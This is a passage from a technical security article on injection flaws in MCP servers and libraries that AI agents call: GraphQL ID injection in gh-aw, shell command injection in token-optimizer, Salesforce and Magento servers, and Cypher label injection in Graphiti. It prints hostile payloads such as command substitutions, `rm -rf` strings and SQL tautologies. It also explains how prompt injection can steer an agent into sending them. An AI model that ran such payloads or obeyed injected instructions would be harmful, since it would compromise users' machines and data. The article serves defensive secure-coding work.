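Everything from `repo-1` to `repo-2` is the argument. Its first quotation mark closes the developer's string, and the text after it completes the star request and begins a change to another repository's topic labels. The argument ends in the middle of a string, so the developer's leftover quotation mark and brackets complete the second change. Unlike the KQL and DQL attacks, this one doesn't need to comment out the leftover text, so a filter that looks for comment symbols would miss it.

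An ID pasted into a `query` is less dangerous, because it can't change the keyword that comes before it. An attacker could close the query and add a mutation after it, but the request would then contain two operations. According to GraphQL's guide to queries, such a request has to name the operation to run, and that name is normally sent outside the query text. The attacker can still add fields to the query and read anything the server's access token allows.

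### Sending the ID as a variable

GraphQL's parameterised interface uses variables. The operation declares each one with a type, and the client sends the values beside the text in a JSON object:

```graphql
mutation AddStar($id: ID!) {
  addStar(input: {starrableId: $id}) { clientMutationId }
}
```

```json
{ "id": "repo-1" }
```

The exclamation mark makes the variable required. Under GraphQL's specification, the server substitutes the value during execution, after it has parsed the query text, so the hostile ID would match no repository. The declared type adds little protection, since `ID` accepts any string.

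A developer who converts old code also has to remove the quotation marks, because GraphQL reads `"$id"` as a three-character string, not as a variable. The library's maintainer left the quotation marks in when sketching a safer interface in reply to the proposal.

That interface would have used a template tag, a JavaScript function that receives the fixed parts of a string and the inserted values separately. The tag could have turned each value into a variable automatically. In August 2019 the maintainer decided to keep the existing interface and add a warning to the documentation. Octokit's *graphql.js* still includes that warning, with an example that uses variables. The warning helps only developers who read it, and the library still accepts any string.

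### Three raw IDs in gh-aw

The flagged code in gh-aw is written in Go and creates project boards on GitHub. In outline, one of its two mutations looked like this:

```go
fmt.Sprintf(`mutation {
  createProjectV2(input: {ownerId: "%s", title: "%s"}) { ... }
}`, ownerId, escapeGraphQLString(title))
```

`Sprintf` replaces each `%s` with the next value in the list. The code escaped the title but not the owner's ID. The other mutation, which links a project to a repository, had both IDs pasted in directly. Elsewhere in the same file, the code escaped the repository's owner and name in a query.

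The fix is pull request 40757, GitHub's *[code-scanning-fix] Fix workflow-graphql-id-unescaped*. An automated workflow generated it with Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. When it opened for review on 22 June, it escaped all three IDs with `escapeGraphQLString` but still pasted them into the query text. A second automated workflow reviewed this version and requested tests with a quotation mark or a backslash in an ID.

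The alert's severity was only "Warning", which seems right. The pull request calls the IDs "opaque and currently safe", and an attacker would need to make GitHub's API return an ID containing a quotation mark. The pull request describes no way to do that, or for an agent to supply its own ID.

The code depended on the format of these IDs, which GitHub controls and has changed before. GitHub's *GraphQL global ID migration update* warned that programs that decoded the old IDs might break, and advised developers to treat IDs as opaque strings. It guaranteed that each ID would be unique, but not which characters it would contain.

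The code's safety also depended on where `ownerId` came from, which the line that builds the query doesn't show. If a developer copied that line unchanged into an MCP server and made `owner_id` a tool parameter, the flaw would be exploitable.

### Why the missing escape was easy to overlook

In Go, raw and escaped IDs are both strings, so the compiler accepts either. Escaping doesn't change a normal ID, so tests that use real IDs would pass with or without the escaping function. A developer could leave the function out of any new query, and only a careful reading or a specialised scan will detect the omission.

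With variables instead, the text of the first mutation would be a constant:

```go
const createProject = `mutation($owner: ID!, $title: String!) {
  createProjectV2(input: {ownerId: $owner, title: $title}) {
    projectV2 { id }
  }
}`
```

This query text has no place to insert a raw value. The `owner` variable is required, so if the developer forgets to supply it, the server rejects the request the first time the code runs. Another developer could still write a new query with `Sprintf`, but a reviewer only has to check whether the query text is constant, rather than trace each value to see whether the code escapes it.

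Escaping also fails if the escaping function has a bug. Weaviate is a database for searching text by meaning, and its Python client builds GraphQL from the caller's search text. According to a changelog on the site of Safety CLI, which checks Python packages for known flaws, the client had an injection flaw because it escaped backslashes incorrectly. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting weaviate-client package* (2024) lists 3.26.5 and 4.6.7 as the first fixed versions.

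As in DQL, a function that escapes quotation marks but not backslashes lets an attacker break out of the string. *CVE-2026-54658* (Kandhare, 2026) describes the same omission in a query builder for the ClickHouse database, a flaw that scored 9.8 out of 10.

An ordinary quoted string in GraphQL can't contain a line break, so the function has to write one as `\n`, or even a harmless two-line comment will cause a syntax error. Block strings, in triple quotation marks, allow line breaks, but unescaped input can end them early, as with DQL's triple-quoted strings. With a variable, developers don't have to write this handling themselves, because an ordinary JSON library encodes the value.

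### A warning that didn't stop the query

The `gql` template tag in the JavaScript package specifyjs checked inserted values for dangerous characters (braces, parentheses and colons). GitLab's *GHSA-5c7w-4wm3-85vw* (2026), published in July, reports that when the tag found one, it issued a warning but still joined the value to the query. In an agent's server, such a warning would probably go to a log that nobody reads until after the query has run.

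Since version 0.2.136, the tag throws an error instead, so developers must use variables. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (5.3 out of 10).

The new version is much better, but a list of five characters doesn't cover every injection, because GraphQL needs only white space to separate fields. If a developer inserts a field name from the agent into the query, and the agent supplies `name email` instead of `name`, the query returns an extra field. The check also rejects harmless text, such as a comment with a colon in it. That is tolerable because the tag's error message directs developers to variables, where a colon causes no trouble.

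A developer can't judge such a helper by its name. Some JavaScript libraries offer a `gql` tag that only joins the strings, so code that uses one may look safer than it is.

### Field names, types and directives

A variable can replace only an input value. It can't supply the name of a field or type or turn a query into a mutation, and GraphQL has no equivalent of Kusto's `table()` function for supplying names or structure.

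Directives fall partly on each side of the line. A directive is an instruction, marked with `@`, that changes how the server handles part of a request. Its name has to be in the text, but a variable can supply its arguments. The standard directives `@include` and `@skip` therefore let a caller switch a field on or off:

```graphql
query GetUser($id: ID!, $withEmail: Boolean!) {
  user(id: $id) {
    name
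    email @include(if: $withEmail)
  }
}
```

The developer wrote both field names, and the caller controls only one true-or-false value. For a tool with a few optional fields, this is safer than accepting a list of names and pasting it into the query. A tool with dozens could use an allowlist of field names.

Sort order is easier to handle safely than in SQL if the API accepts it as an enumeration argument, because code can pass the value as a variable and the server rejects any value that the schema doesn't list. A string-escaping function can't protect an enumeration value pasted into the query text, because GraphQL writes these values without quotation marks. The unquoted durations in the Dynatrace server had the same problem.

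### When the value reaches a second parser

GraphQL variables keep a value from altering the GraphQL text, but they don't protect other queries the server builds from that value. The database Dgraph accepts GraphQL requests and translates them into its own query language. In CVE-2026-44840, that translation pasted a password from the request between quotation marks in the second language. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-44840*, a quotation mark in the password closed the string and let the caller add to the database query. Sending the password as a GraphQL variable would not have prevented this, because the pasting happened inside Dgraph. Version 25.3.4 escapes backslashes first and then quotation marks, since the reverse order would double the backslashes added to escape the quotation marks.

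GitLab's MCP server guards against a milder form of this. GitLab treats certain lines in a comment, such as `/close`, as commands called quick actions. An agent's comment reaches the API safely as a variable, but GitLab could then run a quick action in it. The tool that posts comments therefore checks for quick actions before it builds the variables.

### Storing the operations on the server

If every changing value is passed as a variable, the text of an operation stays the same, and the server can store it in advance. swyx's *GraphQL Variables and Persisted Queries* gives this as the main reason for using variables. The client then sends an identifier and the values, and the server rejects any operation it hasn't stored. GraphQL's security guidance calls these stored texts trusted documents and suggests using a hash of the text as the identifier.

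Automatic persisted queries have a similar name but don't provide this protection, because any client can register a new query. They save bandwidth by letting a client send a hash in place of a query it has sent before.

An MCP server suits stored operations well, because a tool already has a fixed name and a list of typed parameters. In the design that GitLab's *MCP GraphQL Integration* describes, each tool's operation sits in its own file. A comment posted by an agent goes through these steps:

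1. The server checks the arguments against the tool's input schema and by default refuses any that the schema doesn't declare.
2. The tool converts the arguments into GraphQL variables.
3. GitLab runs the stored `createNote` mutation with those variables and the calling user's identity and access token.

The agent never supplies query text. GitLab's tests compare every operation file with the API's schema at build time, and an automated code check flags any operation written as a string inside the Ruby code. That check would have flagged a query like the one in gh-aw whether or not somebody had escaped the values. The design allows an exception for operations that Ruby code has to assemble, and names one class that does so, `WorkItemsQueryBuilder`, which a security reviewer should examine first.

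The software company Apollo sells GraphQL tools and publishes an MCP server that can put any GraphQL API in front of an agent. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, an audit by the company itself, the server turns operations that developers have written into tools. It also has an optional raw-query tool, `execute`, for operations that the agent writes. The `mutation_mode` setting controls changes to data:

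| Setting | Mutations written in advance | Mutations written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `none` (default) | Unavailable | Refused |
| `explicit` | Available as tools | Refused |
| `all` | Available as tools | Allowed if valid under the schema |

Enabling `execute` removes most of the benefit of stored operations, even with the default setting, because the agent can then read any field that the schema and the access token allow. The server first checks the agent's text against the schema, but the injected star request above would pass that check because both of its changes are valid GraphQL.

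Stored operations also don't stop an attacker from using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. Lawrence acknowledges that a prompt injection can steer an agent into running a valid mutation, and that `mutation_mode` applies to the whole server and doesn't require approval for each call. An operator can require a specific permission for each operation, but has to maintain the list of permissions by hand.

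The stored text also needs protection. If Apollo's server loads its operations from a shared online collection, an edit there takes effect within about a minute, without review. Anyone who can edit the collection can change what a tool does, which is more power than an injected argument would give them. Keeping operations in local files, under the same code review as the rest of the program, avoids this. GraphQL's *Trusted documents* also recommends code review and automated checks, since a trusted developer can still write an unsafe operation.

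### How many cases are public

As of early December 2026, no published advisory appears to describe GraphQL injection through an agent-supplied argument. The gh-aw alert concerned an agent project but not an agent's argument. The specifyjs and Weaviate advisories cover general-purpose libraries. Weaviate's is probably the closest, because an application could easily pass an agent's search text to the vulnerable methods.

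Such a case would be hard to find even if it existed. Advisories often carry a number from CWE, a public catalogue of software weakness types, but GraphQL injection doesn't always get the same number. The gh-aw alert has the number for SQL injection, the specifyjs advisory has a broader one for query languages, and Snyk filed the Weaviate flaw, which has no CVE number, under code injection.

The term "GraphQL injection" is also ambiguous. PentesterLab's *GraphQL Injection*, a glossary entry from a security training company, uses it to mean an argument that passes through GraphQL intact and then causes SQL or shell injection in the code behind it. Dgraph's flaw fits that definition, but the gh-aw code does not.

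## Shell commands in the token-optimizer and Salesforce servers

Many tools run a command-line program instead of querying a database, often by passing a line of text to a shell. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands, such as `sh` on Linux and macOS or `cmd.exe` on Windows. Pasting an argument into that text allows command injection, the most frequent class of flaw in MCP servers and one of the most damaging. A database account limits what injected SQL can do, but an injected shell command can do anything the user running the server can do, including deleting files and reading stored passwords.

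### What a shell does before a program starts

This line counts a user's entries in some log files and then prints the date:

```sh
grep "$USER" *.log | wc -l; date
```

Before `grep` starts, the shell processes the text in several steps:

1. It finds the operators. The pipe and the semicolon divide the line into three commands, and the pipe sends the output of `grep` to `wc`.
2. It splits each command into words at the spaces, except inside quotation marks.
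3. It replaces the variable `$USER` with its content, such as `ada`.
4. It replaces `*.log` with the names of the matching files.
5. It removes the quotation marks and starts the program with the resulting list of words.

`grep` therefore receives a list such as `ada`, `april.log` and `may.log`, with no dollar sign, asterisk or quotation marks.

During the third step, the shell also performs command substitution. If the line contains `$(date)`, the shell runs `date` and replaces `$(date)` with the output. Backticks around a command do the same. The inner command runs before the outer program starts, so no check inside the outer program can stop it.

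Many MCP servers use Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its `exec` function runs a string as a shell command, and the Node.js documentation page *Child process* warns developers never to pass unsanitised input to this function.

### Double quotes around a username

The server token-optimizer-mcp has a tool called `smart_user` that looks up accounts on the machine. According to DevGuard's *GHSA-49mq-fc6q-3h46* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-55157, the tool runs a command like this:

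```javascript
await execAsync(
  `getent passwd "${username}" || grep "^${username}:" /etc/passwd`
);
```

`getent passwd` looks up one account, and `||` runs `grep` on the system's account file only if that lookup fails. JavaScript replaces both copies of `${username}` with the argument before the shell receives the text.

The double quotes do some good. Inside them, a space doesn't start a new word and a semicolon doesn't start a new command. However, the shell still expands variables and runs command substitutions there. The advisory's hostile username is `$(id > /tmp/TOKEN_OPTIMIZER_SMART_USER_ID)`, which changes the first half of the command to:

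```sh
getent passwd "$(id > /tmp/TOKEN_OPTIMIZER_SMART_USER_ID)"
```

The shell runs `id`, which reports the current user, and writes the result to a file, so `getent` receives an empty name and fails. The shell then runs `id` again as it prepares the `grep` command. In the advisory's test of version 5.0.1, the tool returned an error even though the injected command had worked. A log that records only whether each call succeeded would show a failed lookup.

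Single quotes are stronger, because a Unix shell treats everything between them as plain text. Their only weakness is that a single quote in the input ends the string. An escaping function fixes this:

| Around the input | What a Unix shell still interprets | What lets input break out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spaces, wildcards, operators, variables and substitutions | Almost any special character |
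| Double quotes | Variables, substitutions and some backslashes | `$(`, a backtick or a double quote |
| Single quotes | Nothing | A single quote |
| Escaping function | Nothing | Nothing, if the function is correct |

Docs.rs' *Function shell_escape* describes a typical escaping function. It puts the input in single quotes and replaces each single quote inside with `'\''`, so `O'Brien` becomes `'O'\''Brien'`. The second quote closes the string, the backslash makes the third an ordinary character, and the fourth opens a new string. The shell joins the pieces into one word.

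A developer who adds such a function to `smart_user` must also remove the double quotes from the template. Single quotes are ordinary characters inside double quotes, so the shell would still run the substitution. The documentation for *shell-quote*, a JavaScript escaping library, also warns against putting quotation marks around its output.

Even with correct shell quoting, `grep` treats the username as a pattern, so given the username `.*`, it would match every account and print the whole file.

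Version 5.1.0 fixes the flaw. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55157* identifies the commit but describes the fix as either an allowlist or a call that avoids the shell, without specifying which. Anyone porting the fix to a modified copy will need to read the commit first to find out.

### A Salesforce query inside a shell command

The server sf-mcp-server lets an agent use Salesforce, a customer database service, through Salesforce's command-line program. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, attributes CVE-2026-26029 to the server's `query_records` tool, which built commands from the caller's input and ran them with `exec`. The flaw has a severity of 7.5 and affects versions before 1.0.3.

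The record doesn't print the vulnerable line. A simple tool with the same design might look like this:

```javascript
exec(`sf data query --query "SELECT Id FROM Account WHERE Name = '${name}'"`);
```

The text inside the double quotes is SOQL, Salesforce's query language, which resembles a SQL `SELECT` and can only read data. The shell parses the line first and uses the double quotes to treat the query as one word. Salesforce then parses the query and uses the single quotes to find the account's name. Those single quotes don't protect against the shell, because they are inside double quotes.

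The argument has to be safe for both the shell and the SOQL parser, even when it is an ordinary company name. In `A$AP Worldwide`, the shell reads `$AP` as a variable and, because that variable is probably unset, removes it. Salesforce then searches for `A Worldwide`, and the agent wrongly reports that no such account exists. The shell leaves `Levi's` unchanged, but the apostrophe closes the SOQL string and the query fails.

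SOQL and the shell each need their own escaping. SOQL escaping puts a backslash before a single quote or a backslash but leaves `$(` unchanged, so command substitution still works. Shell escaping delivers the query to Salesforce exactly as written, so an attacker could use a single quote to end the string early, add conditions and read other accounts.

If the code must use a shell, it should escape the name for SOQL, build the complete query, and then escape that query for the shell. Escaping only the name for the shell would put the escaping function's quotation marks inside the query, where SOQL would interpret them. If a tool accepts a whole condition or query, the Salesforce account's permissions have to limit what the tool can access, as with other raw-query tools.

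### Unix quoting on Windows

CVE-2026-5603 affects magento2-dev-mcp, a server for developers of online shops that use the Magento software. The server runs `magerun2`, a command-line program for managing those shops. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-5603*, lists versions up to 1.0.2 as affected and places the flaw in the function `executeMagerun2Command`.

A security company gives a more specific cause. Armor1, in *How to Check Your MCP Server for CVE-2026-5603's Vulnerability Pattern*, writes that the server used a function called `shellQuote`, whose single quotes fail on Windows. The other evidence contradicts this. NVD doesn't mention Windows, and the original report, Yinci Chen's *elgentos magento2-dev-mcp <=1.0.2 Command Injection* (2026), describes plain interpolation. The server's code on Glama has double quotes around some arguments, none around others and no quoting function:

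```javascript
const command = `db:query --format=${format} "${query}"`;
```

That line is also vulnerable on Linux, and it can break legitimate queries. Magento uses MySQL, which quotes names with backticks, but a Unix shell runs text inside backticks as a command, even within double quotes. If the agent puts backticks around the table name `sales_order`, the shell tries to run a program called `sales_order`, and the name disappears from the query.

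Armor1 may have examined the patched code instead. If so, the patch leaves Windows users exposed, but the other sources don't confirm that.

Armor1 is right that quoting for Unix doesn't work in `cmd.exe`, which treats a single quote as an ordinary character. A Unix shell reads `'Marks & Spencer'` as one word, but `cmd.exe` treats the ampersand as a separator between two commands and would try to run a program called `Spencer'`. In the bug report *Python's subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS*, an input correctly quoted with Python's escaping function, `shlex.quote`, still opened the Windows calculator.

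`cmd.exe` expands variables such as `%PATH%` even inside double quotes, so switching to double quotes isn't enough. According to the *shell-quote* documentation, quoting for `cmd.exe` has no general solution. Tests on a Mac wouldn't reveal these problems.

Magento commands can also pass through more than one shell. elgentos' *Magento 2 Development MCP Server* explains that the server detects Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and sends commands into the container. With Warden, a Docker tool, the server wraps the command as `warden shell -c '...'`, which starts a second shell. An argument needs one layer of quoting for each shell. If the command fails in the container, the server runs it again directly on the developer's machine, so the container doesn't reliably confine an injected command.

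Chen's report lists 11 vulnerable tools, but the code contains at least four more. These four, which clean, flush, enable and disable caches, each accept a list of strings and join it into the command without quotation marks.

Armor1 rates the flaw's severity as critical, while OSV's *GHSA-xqv9-qr76-hfq2* (2026) gives it 5.3 under one version of the scoring system and 1.9 under a newer one. Both scores are based on the assumption that the attacker already has local access. That assumption is doubtful for an agent's server, because a web page can reach the server through prompt injection even if it accepts only local connections.

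Armor1 tells users to update the package, but Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting @elgentos/magento2-dev-mcp package* (2026) states that the fix was in the source repository and not yet in a published release. The publisher has since abandoned the project and directs users to an MCP server built into `magerun2`.

### Starting the program without a shell

An operating system can start a program from a list of arguments, without any shell. In Node.js, the function for this is `execFile`. The repaired Salesforce example looks like this:

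```javascript
const soqlString = (s) => "'" + s.replace(/[\\']/g, "\\$&") + "'";

const query = `SELECT Id FROM Account WHERE Name = ${soqlString(name)}`;
await execFileAsync("sf", ["data", "query", "--query", query]);
```

The argument list works like a bound parameter in SQL. The developer fixes the program and the number of arguments, and each element arrives as one argument whatever characters it contains. `soqlString` is still necessary because Salesforce parses the query afterwards. SoftwareSeni's *Inside CVE-2026-26029, the Salesforce MCP Remote Code Execution* traces the real server's flaw to its use of a single function, `exec`.

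Python's `subprocess` module works the same way:

```python
subprocess.run(["sf", "data", "query", "--query", query])
```

Python's documentation explains that the module doesn't start a shell unless the developer sets `shell=True`, which makes the developer responsible for all quoting.

The code has to build the list from separate values. Some developers instead insert an argument into a string and split that string with `shlex.split`, which follows the shell's rules for separating words. A space in the argument can then add extra elements to the list.

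Armor1's suggested repair has a different mistake. It calls `magerun2` with a list that contains only the user's input. The first argument to `magerun2` is the subcommand name, so the caller would choose which subcommand runs. The list should contain `"db:query"` followed by the query.

Arguments passed as a list should not also be shell-quoted. Drupal (2026), the project behind a widely used website system, received a bug report about an MCP module that escaped each element of a list. There was no shell to remove the quotation marks, so they became part of the arguments and every command failed.

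Leaving out the shell also means giving up its pipes, wildcards and operators. The token-optimizer command uses `||`, so a repaired version needs to handle a failed lookup in JavaScript:

```javascript
async function findUser(username) {
  try {
    const result = await execFileAsync("getent", ["passwd", "--", username]);
    return result.stdout;
  } catch {
    const file = await readFile("/etc/passwd", "utf8");
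    return file.split("\n").find(line => line.split(":")[0] === username);
  }
}
```

The exact comparison also solves the `grep` problem, because `.*` now matches only an account with that literal name.

If a command really needs a Unix shell, an environment variable can carry the argument:

```javascript
await execAsync('getent passwd -- "$NAME" | cut -d: -f6', {
  env: { ...process.env, NAME: username }
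});
```

This command prints the account's home directory. The shell parses the command's constant text before inserting the variable's content. It doesn't search that content for further substitutions, and the double quotes keep the content as one word. The technique doesn't work in `cmd.exe`, which inserts the content of `%NAME%` before it looks for operators.

### What an argument list leaves open

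A program can interpret an argument that begins with a dash as an option, and an attack that exploits this is called option injection. Suppose a search tool runs `grep` with the argument list `["-r", text, "notes"]`. If the agent searches for `-v`, `grep` treats it as the option for printing lines that don't match, and treats the folder name `notes` as the text to search for.

By convention, `--` marks the end of the options, so `["-r", "--", text, "notes"]` fixes the search tool. `findUser` uses `--` for the same purpose. Not every program follows this convention, so a developer has to check. If no legitimate value begins with a dash, the tool can reject any that do. When a value belongs to an option, the code can put the option and its value in one array element, as in `--author-name=${name}`.

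Options can be as dangerous as shell operators. The mcp-shell server runs an agent's commands if the program is on an allowlist. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55582* reports that the default list included `git` but that the server had no argument rules for individual programs. Git's `-c` option can define an alias, a new subcommand that runs any shell command. The default Docker image was vulnerable even though its secure mode was on.

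The same allowlist contained `/bin/bash`. NVD's *CVE-2026-55581* explains that the server checked only the first word of each command, so a caller could run any shell code with bash's `-c` option. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026), the server used Go's `exec.CommandContext`, which starts programs directly, as `execFile` does. This gave no protection because the program it started was itself a shell. Version 0.6.0 fixes both flaws.

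Other programs run code as a side feature. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0009*, a secure-coding guide for Python, gives the example of `find`, whose `-exec` option runs another command even when Python uses no shell. An allowlist of programs therefore needs an allowlist of options for each program. It is usually easier to write a separate tool for each task, with the program and its options fixed in the code.

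Windows batch files are a further exception, because only `cmd.exe` can run them. Sun explains in *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True* that when a program starts a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, Windows adds `cmd.exe /c` to the front of the command. The arguments then go through a shell that the developer never requested. Contrary to the normal advice, Python's documentation suggests setting `shell=True` when passing untrusted arguments to a batch file, so that Python can at least escape special characters.

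According to the Node.js documentation, `execFile` can't start batch files. This affects the Salesforce repair because Salesforce's program starts from a `.cmd` file on Windows. A developer whose call fails there may add `shell: true`, which restores the vulnerability even though the code still appears to pass its arguments as a list. A newer Node.js page, available in Chinese as *在 Windows 上生成 .bat 和 .cmd 文件*, advises against using that option with `spawn`, a closely related function.

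Skipping the batch file is safer. It usually does little more than start another program with a script, and the server can do that itself. For `magerun2`, which is written in PHP, the server can start `php` and pass the path of the `magerun2` file as the first argument.

### Can a port number carry a command?

The most severe rating among these cases belongs to a flaw that probably doesn't work as described. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-54994, gives a severity of 9.3 to create-mcp-server-stdio. The server has a tool that finds which application is using a network port. In shortened form, the advisory prints this code:

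```typescript
server.tool("which-app-on-port", { port: z.number() }, async ({ port }) => {
  exec(`lsof -t -i tcp:${port}`, (error, pidStdout) => {
    const pid = pidStdout.trim();
    exec(`ps -p ${pid} -o comm=`, ...);
  });
});
```

`lsof` finds the process that uses the port, and `ps` looks up its name. According to the advisory, a prompt injection could make the model send `; rm -rf /tmp;#` as the port, which would make the shell delete files.

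That argument is a string, but the schema requires a number. The MCP library for TypeScript checks arguments against the schema before it calls the handler, and `z.number()` rejects strings without trying to convert them, so the handler would never run. If the caller sends a number, JavaScript converts it to digits, perhaps with a sign, a decimal point or the letter `e`, or to the word `Infinity` if it is too large. None of these can start a new command in a shell.

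The advisory gives no test result. It also describes the injection as affecting `ps`, although the port goes into the `lsof` command. Its wording closely matches OSV's *GHSA-6jx8-rcjx-vmwf*, an advisory for a different server, so the author may have reused a description without adapting it to a numeric parameter.

The advisory's recommendation to replace `exec` with `execFile` is still sensible. The package is named like a project template, so developers may copy its code, and anyone who then changed `port` to a text parameter such as `host` would create a real vulnerability. Version 0.0.13 contains the fix.

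The second `exec` call also has an ordinary bug that appears when two processes use the port. Its `pid` comes from `lsof`, which prints one process number per line, and a line break separates commands in a shell. The shell would run `ps` for the first process and then try to run the second number as a program. The number check on `port` doesn't cover `pid`.

An enforced numeric type is therefore as strong a defence in a shell command as in a SQL query. Consistent with this, Chen's list for the Magento server includes only free-text parameters, although the same code also pastes in `jobs`, a number, and `format`, an enumeration. The server declares `storeId` as a string, and requiring an integer would have prevented injection through it without any quoting.

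Numbers still need a range, because a negative number begins with a dash and some programs give it a special meaning. A tool that runs `kill` to stop a process could accept −1 as a valid integer, but `kill` can interpret −1 as every process the user is allowed to stop. The schema should require a positive process number and a port between 1 and 65535.

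## Labels and filter keys passed through the Graphiti and LangGraph libraries

An MCP server can expose an injection flaw even if its own code contains no query text, because a library may build the query several function calls after the tool receives its argument. This happened with Graphiti, a library that stores an agent's memories in a graph database. LangGraph, a library for building agents, had a similar flaw that was harder for agents to reach.

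### From `entity_types` to a Cypher query

Graphiti, made by Zep, turns conversations and documents into a graph in which each entity, such as a person or company, is a node and each fact connects two nodes. The `search_nodes` tool in Graphiti's MCP server has an optional `entity_types` parameter, which lets an agent limit a search to certain types of entity, such as people and organisations.

The databases behind Graphiti use a query language called Cypher. In shortened form, that search looks like this:

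```cypher
MATCH (n:Entity)
WHERE n:Person|Organization AND n.group_id IN $group_ids
RETURN n.name
```

`Entity`, `Person` and `Organization` are labels, which mark what kind of thing a node represents. The first line finds every node labelled `Entity` and calls it `n`. The vertical bar means "or". Neo4j's *Filter by labels* writes this kind of test in a longer form, `WHERE (this0:Movie OR this0:Film)`, and KGLite's *Cypher Reference*, the manual for another graph database, also describes the vertical bar. `$group_ids` is a bound parameter. Groups keep sets of memories apart, for example one set per customer.

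The labels come from the agent by this route:

```python
# the server's search_nodes handler
search_filters = SearchFilters(node_labels=entity_types)
results = await client.search_(query=query, search_filter=search_filters)

# the library, several calls later
node_labels = '|'.join(filters.node_labels)
node_label_filter = 'n:' + node_labels
```

The server's code, Glama's *graphiti_mcp_server.py*, declares `entity_types` as a list of strings and passes it to the Graphiti library unchecked. The library didn't check it either, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2504* (2026), an advisory for CVE-2026-32247. Any Cypher in one of those strings therefore became part of the query.

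A reviewer can't see this from the handler, because it fills in a field of an object, which is normally a safe way to pass data. The library's documentation on Mintlify shows `node_labels` with the harmless example `["Person", "Organization"]`.

Unusual labels could also cause errors when no one intended an attack. *Neo4j* (Durusau, 2013) describes a script that failed on the label `expert-Validation` because Cypher doesn't allow a hyphen in an unquoted name. An agent that searched Graphiti for an entity type with that name would have had the same problem.

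### What a hostile label could do

The label test comes before the group condition in the same `WHERE` clause. Cypher evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so an `OR` in the label text could make the query return nodes from other groups. Binding `$group_ids` keeps the group IDs from changing the query, but the labels can still change the rest of the clause.

Even without injection, an agent using Graphiti's own server can search any group whose ID it knows, because `search_nodes` accepts `group_ids` from the caller and doesn't check whether the caller may read those groups. Injection also lets the agent search groups whose IDs it doesn't know.

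According to OSV, an attacker could also change or delete graph data, as far as the database account's permissions allow. This is less certain on Neo4j, the server's default database, because Zep's search functions send their queries with the option `routing_='r'`. This option selects read mode in the driver, and Neo4j normally rejects writes in that mode. However, the option is meant for directing traffic within a cluster, so an operator shouldn't rely on it for security. It may have no effect on the other databases.

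An attacker who controls the agent may not need injection to delete memories, because the server's `clear_graph` tool deletes everything in the groups it is given. As with the Dynatrace server's raw-query tool, injection matters more if `clear_graph` needs approval or the operator has blocked it.

The severity score is 8.1 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-32247* (2026), dates from 12 March. An assessment added the next day recorded no exploitation.

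### Comparing the four databases

Graphiti supports four databases. The flaw affected Neo4j, FalkorDB and Amazon's Neptune but not Kuzu, for which the library passed labels as parameters and so needed no filter to prevent label injection. The same calling code and hostile `node_labels` list were dangerous only with the other three databases, which is good evidence that the fault lay in how the library built the query.

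The comparison doesn't show that Zep chose parameters for security, because Kuzu needed separate query text for other reasons. For example, Zep's code stores each fact in Kuzu as an extra node between two entities rather than as a direct connection. Kuzu also requires every node to belong to one table, so Graphiti probably keeps the entity types as ordinary data in a list, which a query can compare with a parameter.

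The Kuzu queries still interpolate some numbers, such as the length of a search vector, instead of binding them as parameters. These numbers are safe because the program calculates them. Operators of Graphiti's own server couldn't switch to Kuzu because the server's code connects only to Neo4j or FalkorDB.

Cypher does have a way to compare labels as data. The function `labels(n)` returns a node's labels as a list of strings:

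```cypher
WHERE any(label IN labels(n) WHERE label IN $labels)
  AND n.group_id IN $group_ids
```

This query's text is the same whatever labels the agent supplies. It runs more slowly, though, because the database can't start from only the nodes that have the requested label. This hardly matters in a full-text search, since the search index has already selected a few nodes, but a search by similarity of meaning might have to examine many more.

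### The repair in version 0.28.2

Zep chose validation instead of binding. Version 0.28.2 checks `node_labels` in the `SearchFilters` object and again in the functions that build the query text. It also checks the labels that the library writes when it saves an entity. CVE Reports (2026), in *CVE-2026-32247*, describes the check as a regular expression for Cypher identifiers. A check of this kind might look like this:

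```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z_][A-Za-z0-9_]*", label):
    raise ValueError("Invalid label")
```

The pattern excludes spaces, punctuation and every Cypher operator written with symbols. A keyword such as `OR` can still match, but only as a whole label, so it can't join two conditions.

Such a check also rejects some legitimate labels. According to the Neo4j manual that Durusau quotes, any non-empty Unicode string can be a label, and unusual ones work in Cypher if they are put in backticks. Quoting would have preserved labels such as `expert-Validation`, but the library would have had to quote labels correctly for three databases. Plain letters, digits and underscores are safe in all three. The stricter rule is reasonable for entity types, which developers usually name like classes in a program.

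The same release fixed a narrower flaw in `group_ids`. Before running a full-text search on Neo4j, the library builds a search string in the syntax of Lucene, a text-search engine. It cleaned the agent's search words but put each group ID between quotation marks unchanged. It passed this string to Cypher as a parameter, so a malicious ID couldn't change the Cypher query but could change the Lucene search inside it. The later condition on `$group_ids` still filtered the results, which is probably why OSV considers this flaw narrower.

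Zep's developers already knew that some names needed validation. Before the fix, Graphiti's main module, as shown on Glama, imported functions called `validate_group_id` and `validate_excluded_entity_types`. But the labels and group IDs used in searches reached the database by other routes.

### A bound value beside a pasted key

LangGraph can save an agent's state after each step, so that an application can resume the work or look through its history. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. A class called `SqliteSaver` stores checkpoints in SQLite, with a JSON object of metadata for each one. To find checkpoints, an application passes a dictionary such as `{"user": "ada"}`, and the library turns each entry into a condition:

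```sql
json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.user') = ?
```

`json_extract` reads one field from the metadata, and `$.user` is the path to that field. The library bound the value, `ada`, but pasted the key, `user`, into the text. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-67644, gives the hostile key `x') OR '1'='1`, which produces:

```sql
json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.x') OR '1'='1') = ?
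```

According to the advisory, this returns every checkpoint. As printed, it would most likely fail with a syntax error, because the key closes the bracket after `json_extract` and leaves the developer's own closing bracket unmatched. An attacker could still exploit the flaw with a key that keeps the brackets balanced.

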